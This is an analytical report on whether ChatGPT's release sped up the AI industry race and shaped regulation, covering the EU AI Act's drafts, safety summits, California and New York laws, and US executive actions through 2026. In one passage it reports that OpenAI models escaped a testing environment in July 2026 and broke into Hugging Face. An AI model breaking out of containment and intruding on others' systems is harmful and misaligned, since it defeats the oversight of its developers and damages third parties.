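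A signal works only if it reaches somebody. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had made no public promise that it could be caught breaking, and its rivals had no way of knowing that it was holding back to prevent a race. OpenAI seems to have heard only that Anthropic had a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of the project reached OpenAI in mid-November and prompted Altman to tell employees to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks", one of them recalled. If they are right, Anthropic's restraint looked like a threat from the outside. *Decoding Intentions* warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some of their audience.

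Reuters's sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old, during a feud over which company would go public first. Still, their story fits what Roose's sources told him within ten weeks of the launch. In his account, an executive announced the project in mid-November with a two-week deadline, and ChatGPT was out thirteen days later. Some of OpenAI's leaders worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4, which was the only one of these two reasons that OpenAI's launch post mentioned.

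Forbes gave a different account in February 2023, which Willison quotes. It reported that Altman had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on more specialised products. OpenAI returned to it in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. This explains why OpenAI already had a chatbot, but not why it needed to launch one in thirteen days. According to another account that Willison quotes, the launch was so rushed that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it.

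There is good evidence that fear of being upstaged was one of OpenAI's motives. The rival it feared was probably Anthropic, though nobody has proved this.

### Would the race have started anyway?

One defence of OpenAI is that somebody would have released a chatbot soon anyway. OpenAI itself probably would have. Reuters's sources said the company had at one point considered launching its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Roose reported a similar plan. On that timetable, rushing the release brought the first popular chatbot forward by a little over three months.

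By Amodei's estimate, holding Claude back gained the world a few months compared with releasing it in the summer of 2022, but the rumours about it may have lost the world about as many compared with never building it. Anthropic had hoped that a company could train frontier models without speeding up everybody else, and in this case it seems to have failed despite trying hard. Amodei deserves credit for giving up a large commercial opportunity, but restraint that relies on keeping a frontier model secret fails as soon as somebody talks.

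A later start would also have had a drawback, because the public would have used GPT-4 first instead of a chatbot running on an older, weaker model. That would have been a bigger jump, and Altman's argument for gradual release was that people should use the weak versions first.

Amodei has also replied by shifting the blame to Google. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Google's reaction "might be ten times more important than anything else". This argument has some merit, because Google had far more money, engineers and computing power than OpenAI, and its decision to answer with products turned one start-up's success into an industry-wide contest. OpenAI, meanwhile, was not trying to stir up public excitement. Two people who saw the exchange told Roose that in December 2022 Altman asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying ChatGPT had reached two million users, because he thought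 it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

But Google's response can't be an alternative explanation for the race, because Google was reacting to ChatGPT. Google might still have reacted in 2023 without ChatGPT, since a challenge to its search business was probably coming anyway. Microsoft was already planning in October 2022 to build OpenAI's image generator into Bing. The new Bing of February 2023 ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed the following month, and OpenAI had nearly finished that model before ChatGPT came out. It is less clear whether Google would have declared a code red over a search engine with 3% of the market, because ChatGPT's 30 million users were what made the threat believable.

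Some people accept that ChatGPT sped up the race but see no harm in it. If there has to be a race, they would rather have it while models are weak, because mistakes do less damage then. Bard's error, for example, cost shareholders a great deal of money but hurt nobody else. Altman's compute overhang argument also favours an early start.

This argument works only if racing early reduces racing later, and there is little sign that it did. By June 2026, when models were far more capable, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over everything from product launches to the date of their stock market debuts. "It's all-out war between these guys", Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters. He expected each company to respond quickly to every release by the other. An early race may still have been worthwhile for the warning it gave, but that depends on governments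 and developers using the extra time well, which the labs could not count on when they began racing.

### Companies raced, but did states?

Anthropic's forecast held for companies. Google had deliberately held back a kind of product, and released one because a rival had done so first. Later rounds of competition matched the forecast even more closely, because technical progress triggered them. Reuters reported that around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its equivalent, Codex.

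The start of the race fits Anthropic's forecast less well. ChatGPT ran on a model that was already months old, so its popularity as a product triggered the race much more than any scientific advance did. The forecast also took little foresight, because Anthropic published it a month after Nadella had declared a race in front of reporters. ChatGPT brought the race to release chatbots forward, probably by months rather than years. Its effect on investment was large at OpenAI, but at Microsoft it is harder to separate from earlier plans.

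Competition between states should be judged separately from competition between companies, because a Chinese company that copies an American one is not the Chinese government. *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023), published on 17 January 2023, already placed the chatbot in a contest between the United States and China, even though OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China or Hong Kong. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing a rival for March, and DeepSeek followed two years later. This is good evidence that commercial competition spread quickly from the United States to China.

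Governments were competing over AI before ChatGPT. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. By July 2025 the White House was calling its AI strategy "Winning the Race". The forecast that nations would race was therefore partly right, though they competed mainly for reasons that predated ChatGPT. Washington had more reason to worry about R1 than Beijing had had to worry about ChatGPT, because R1 showed that a Chinese company had drawn level with the American leader. This competition still falls well short of the danger Anthropic had in mind, in which a government deploys a system it does not trust because it fears that another government will do so first.

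## Did ChatGPT change the EU AI Act?

Altman expected gradual release to give governments time to "put regulation in place". The European Union is the best place to check this because it was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT came out, so we can use the dates on its drafts to tell which ideas came before the release and which came after.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each decide on their own amendments, and then all three negotiate a final text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair, called the presidency, does much of the redrafting. The drafts of the AI Act differ most in how they treat general-purpose AI, the Act's term for AI that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

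| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None of their own |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | None, unless they choose a regulated use themselves |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Some of the duties for high-risk AI, with wide exceptions |
| November 2022 | Council's position, adopted on 6 December | High-risk duties, in a form the Commission would decide later |
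| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT's release* | |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties written into the law for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set out to regulate AI by its use, sorting uses into four levels from minimal to unacceptable risk. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk, and its developer has to meet strict requirements. This approach suits a product with one purpose but works badly for a language model, because the same model can screen applicants, write poems and draft legal letters, and its developer doesn't know which of these a customer will choose.

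Member governments noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report dated 22 November 2021, announced a new title in the Act for AI that "can be used for many different purposes". Slovenia, which held the presidency, proposed excluding such systems from the Act unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The company that chose the high-risk use would then carry the duties, even if it had bought the model from a lab and knew little about how it worked.

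France held the next presidency and reversed this. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), placed duties on the original developer of any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use. The developer would have to manage risks, check its training data, monitor the system after release and keep technical documentation for ten years. It could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. The EU generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and modest revenue or assets, so Anthropic, with roughly 50 employees that summer, might have qualified for the exemption.

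The Czech presidency finished the Council of the EU's position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which is dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text unanimously a week earlier. Its definition of AI already mentioned "generative AI systems", but it left the hardest question, how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, to the Commission. The Commission would have to decide this in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected that it was "not appropriate" to leave such a central question to the EU's administrators.

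Ministers adopted the Council's position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, but the ambassadors had settled the wording before its release.

The principle that developers of general-purpose AI should have duties of their own therefore predates ChatGPT. Earlier releases may have prompted it, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had let outside developers use since 2020. If so, this supports Altman's broader argument but gives ChatGPT less of the credit. GPT-3's influence is doubtful, though, because the Council's examples, which include image and speech recognition, question answering and translation, resemble the services a cloud-computing company sells more than a response to GPT-3.

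### Parliament turns to the models

In November 2022 the Council expected Parliament's committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023. The full Parliament did not vote until 14 June, so its members were still drafting when Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 were released to the public. By April a negotiating draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), mentioned "foundation models". Parliament's eventual definition covered models that developers train "on broad data at scale" and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

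Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before release, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to tell users that they were dealing with AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* called these obligations "perhaps the most significant change" from the Commission's and Council's drafts. Parliament adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers.

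Unlike the Council's duties, these were set out in the law itself, so nobody had to wait for the Commission to write them. They also applied to a model however customers used it, so a developer could no longer avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions.

The timing and content of this change both suggest that ChatGPT caused much of it. Rules about illegal output and copyrighted training data fit chatbots and image generators much better than speech recognition. ChatGPT's effect is harder to separate from that of the rest of the AI boom, because GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a six-month pause both appeared in March 2023, while Parliament was still working on the Act. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably have caused a similar stir in time for the June vote.

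### Pressure from labs and governments

OpenAI began lobbying on the Act before it released ChatGPT. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI supported the separate category of foundation models, which carried fewer duties than the high-risk category. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

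Gradual release was supposed to give governments time, but OpenAI used some of that time to argue for lighter rules. Its argument about GPT-3 was still reasonable, and a company can expect regulation without welcoming every draft. Others also argued for lighter rules. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, asked Parliament's drafters to cover only models above a certain level of capability and versatility, and to exempt narrow ones such as weather models.

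The most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. A year earlier, all three had joined the unanimous vote for a text that would have imposed some requirements on general-purpose systems. France's presidency had drafted the first such requirements, although a presidency is supposed to broker a compromise rather than promote its own country's view.

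Since then, the AI boom had given these governments companies to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, was becoming France's main rival to OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments argued for regulating applications and leaving the models mostly unregulated, which was close to Slovenia's 2021 draft. Altman had hoped that early products would teach governments about the risks, but governments also learned from them how much money was at stake. The model rules were almost dropped from the Act because of the hope of building a European champion.

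Foundation models were still an open topic when the negotiators prepared for their fifth and last round (Council of the EU, 2023). A draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted models from most duties if their developers published the weights and other technical information under an open-source licence. Later that week the negotiators reached a deal that kept binding rules for models. Developers could use codes to show that they were complying, which was a smaller role for codes than the three governments had wanted.

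### The rules for models

The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

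Developers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. According to the extracts in *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, they must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from hacking and theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

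Under Article 51 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. A computer that performs a billion billion calculations per second would need about 116 days to reach that threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were building models with systemic risk.

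The Council's drafts from before ChatGPT had no such tier. They tied a developer's duties to what customers might do with the system, whereas the threshold depends only on how much computing went into training the model. Given the scaling laws, that amount is a rough guide to a model's abilities, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or move a model into the stricter tier even if its training stayed below 10^25 operations.

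### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The Act states these duties in general terms, so it can be unclear what counts as an adequate evaluation. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to answer such questions. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires developers to write down how they will identify and limit severe risks, much as several labs already did in their own safety frameworks.

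Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties behind it. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they do not follow an approved code or a European standard. A company that refuses to sign therefore has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

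OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. No large Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

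Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal to sign the Code of Practice did limited damage. Releasing Llama openly doesn't free the company from the Act either, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But the signatures are weak evidence that the labs changed their behaviour. The safety chapter resembles what some signatories were already doing, and signing mainly gives a company an easier way to prove compliance.

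### Enforcement begins, and other rules slip

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission had no power to enforce them for another year.

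Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

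The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

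Meanwhile, the EU delayed much of the rest of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* (2026), a trade body's account for its members, Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that standards and support would be ready first.

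After the Omnibus, the rules on high-risk uses, which were the centre of the Commission's 2021 proposal, do not yet apply, but the Commission can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models that Parliament and the negotiators wrote after ChatGPT's release. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's powers. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, explained that the Office would have sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

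In one clear case, legislators used the amendment to respond to released products. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

### Did the rules come in time?

Altman's forecast is **partly borne out** on timing, meaning whether binding rules came before the strongest models could do great damage. The Act's rules for AI models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5, and the power to enforce them took another year. No AI catastrophe happened in the meantime, so the EU had time to regulate. But it had begun before ChatGPT, and there is no sign that ChatGPT made the Act arrive sooner. The release may have sped up the rules for models, since they applied a year after the Act entered into force, while the Council's earlier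 draft gave the Commission up to 18 months just to write them.

In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its new powers, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026). It was also unclear whether the Act applied. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

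That exemption has roots in drafts from before ChatGPT. The Council's text of November 2022 already excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems". Such an exclusion is natural in a law about products, because a product usually can't harm the public while it is still in a laboratory. But an AI agent being tested in a laboratory can attack another company's computers if it gets out. Gradual release did little to prepare legislators for this danger, because it gave them plenty of experience with finished products and very little with models that a lab was still testing.

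On content, the forecast is **borne out**. The EU had the idea of regulating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but the boom ChatGPT started led Parliament to add duties that applied whatever the model's use. The stricter tier for the most powerful models came later. The strongest counter-evidence is the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, because it shows that public release could also create opposition to regulation. But the three countries did not get their way, and the final rules for the most powerful models were stricter than anything the Council had agreed before ChatGPT.

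The effect on safety has not yet been tested. The Commission has had its powers for four months and has used them mainly to ask questions. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk also summarised, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check them. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people that autumn, so a developer that misreported its test results would have had a fair chance of going undetected.

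## Did safety summits and national laws follow, and did they bind anyone?

The EU was already writing its AI law when ChatGPT came out, but the United Kingdom and the United States had nothing comparable under way, so they are a better test of Altman's forecast that gradual release would give governments time to regulate. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had hosted a world summit on AI safety and President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order. But most of what governments produced over the next three years was voluntary, and few of the measures were binding in the sense that a company could face legal consequences for ignoring them.

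### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A shared account of the risks, and a plan for governments to test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, but not China | Safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, including China but not the US or the UK | General principles for "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
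| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary principles and research initiatives |

The UK government (2023) presented the Bletchley Declaration as a "world-first agreement", but it required nothing of any company. On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading developers reached a more practical agreement that governments should test next-generation models before release. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law, and some suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

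Under the testing plan, four major developers agreed to open their models to the British government's testers, but nobody could penalise them if they didn't. Less than six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The strongest promise from any of the summits came in Seoul. The UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This is close to the pause rule in Anthropic's scaling policy, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and faces no fine for deciding badly. Ministers in Seoul also recognised that a model might one day be able "to evade human oversight", according to the UK government's *New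 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China took part in those discussions but is not among the governments listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

After Seoul, the summits' focus changed, as did their name. The "AI Safety Summit" of Bletchley became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. In Paris, the organisers sidelined discussion of AI's risks, Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit*, and France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, in part because the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", a spokesperson said, according to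 CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. TIME wrote that it was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a diplomatic meeting, and that China was almost absent. China and the United States both still endorsed the declaration, which was easy because it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the summit's value to India at $200 billion. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the move away from "theoretical hazards". From Seoul onwards, the number of signatories rose at every summit while the promises became weaker.

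### Did officials credit ChatGPT?

Officials rarely attributed the summits and laws to ChatGPT alone. The clearest link is in Britain, where the government set aside £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models and gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples in its announcement. But when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the case for the Bletchley summit that October, he attributed the speed of AI's progress to better chips and more computing power.

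The motives in Washington were more mixed. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI write bad poetry, make fake pictures of his dog and clone voices. Reed said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had also given Biden plenty more to worry about.

Timing is better evidence than these recollections. Governments held their first world summit on AI safety, at Bletchley, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. But GPT-4 and the pause letter also appeared in those months, so the timing is better evidence that the AI boom as a whole influenced governments than that ChatGPT alone did.

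### The safety institutes

The summits' most lasting result was the AI safety institute, a public body whose technical staff test models and study their risks. Britain turned its taskforce into the first one at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Until then, governments had mostly relied on developers to tell them what a new model could do.

Neither institute had the power to make a company hand over a model. The American one signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before release. Both institutes changed their names and some of their purpose in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and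 Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Both bodies survived after the politics that created them had changed. This supports a modest version of Altman's forecast, in which governments use the time to learn. But neither body regulates the companies, because each can test only what they choose to show it.

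### What Washington asked for in 2023

The Biden White House began with promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In July 2023 they agreed to test new systems before release, protect their models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. xAI, which had launched nine days earlier, was not among the seven. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism of their own.

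The executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. It mostly instructed federal agencies, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). But it also used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later threshold, and share their safety test results. This legal duty was light, because developers could still release a model after informing the government.

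Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. The order, the first binding American rule on frontier models, had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump had campaigned on repealing it as an obstacle to innovation, though nobody had shown that it was failing.

### California tries twice

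Congress passed no law on frontier models in these years, so the most important legislative fights were in the states. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

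OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta feared liability for what other people did with its openly released models. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, mainly so that the state would punish developers for disasters rather than prescribe safety measures in advance. After Wiener accepted many of its requests, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but that it was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said that the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill.

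Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models even if nobody used them for anything risky, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Venture capitalists, some academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so the labs were not solely responsible for the veto.

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly one year later. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and must not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its general duty to prevent disasters.

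Anthropic was the only one of the five labs to endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. Neither Google nor xAI endorsed it publicly, and technology trade groups lobbied against it.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for the smallest of them a fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's Act. Even so, the law requires a lab to publish changes to its safety framework and lets the state take it to court for breaking its own rules. Previously, a lab could quietly drop or ignore its framework, and the worst it could expect was bad publicity.

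New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the final deal, but also asked for a federal law.

### Overriding the states

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the growing number of state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology moving this fast. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

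Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later urged Congress to override those laws and not to create any new regulator for AI, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

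### A frightening model changes Washington's mind

In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed the assumptions behind its scaling policy and concluded that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly". It had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it found that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that government engagement was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

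Anthropic had an interest in this finding, which it used to help explain why it was rewriting its own commitments. The finding was still fair, because there was no federal law on frontier models and the White House was trying to get rid of the state laws. Anthropic did point to successes in California, New York and the EU, which had all begun to require the published frameworks for catastrophic risk that the labs had first adopted voluntarily.

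Within four months the US government had changed course. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it gave to only a handful of partners because of its strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government. The order stated that nothing in it authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

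Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's latest public model, which forced the company to withdraw both, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the department was lifting the controls.

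On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and was "bad news". OpenAI had to delay the general release until the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July.

Officials and critics disagreed about whether this was regulation. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress disagreed, as did the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described a licensing system that was voluntary only on paper. The critics are more convincing, because OpenAI had just seen the government take its main rival's best models off the market, which made a request from the same government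 hard to refuse.

The licensing system is strange, though, because its rules are unpublished. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration finished its framework in early August but had still not released it by mid-October. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether the government treats every company alike. Some in the industry had started to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The Atlantic Council warned in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", as had already happened with Biden's order.

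### Two forecasts about governments and industry

The labs expected governments to regulate AI once they saw what it could do. The forecast counts as correct if governments imposed binding rules on frontier models and officials justified those rules by the models' capabilities. By that standard, it is **partly borne out**. California and New York passed laws, and the federal government took two models off the market. But four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, and the only published federal rule was no longer in place.

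Altman's forecast was more accurate than his account of how it would come true. Washington had more than three years of the everyday contact with weak systems that he was counting on, but became less interested in binding rules as the models improved. It then acted within about two months of hearing about Mythos, which almost nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could use. This looks more like the alarm that both Alexander and Anthropic had described in 2023 than like gradual learning. Years of using chatbots may have helped officials take the warning seriously, but nobody can measure that.

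Sceptics of the labs predicted the opposite, that companies would praise regulation in general but resist it once it was binding. This was **borne out** in 2024 for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all fought SB 1047, a bill that could have forced them to change how they built models. Resistance was weaker in 2025, when SB 53 mainly required labs to write down what several were already doing. Anthropic is a partial exception because it eventually accepted SB 1047, though only after helping to weaken the bill's enforcement.

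A more charitable explanation is that a company could sincerely support regulation while thinking SB 1047 a bad law, since it was untested and vague in places. The change of position on SB 53 does not show which explanation is right, because SB 53 was both clearer and weaker. Campaign spending is harder to reconcile with support for regulation. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to fight what they regarded as excessive AI regulation. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the donors, though he gave his own money and not the company's.

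### The position in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to set up internal safety controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised it before.

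Under the accord, the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. This was the White House's second set of voluntary promises in three years, although the companies signing it knew what had happened to Fable.

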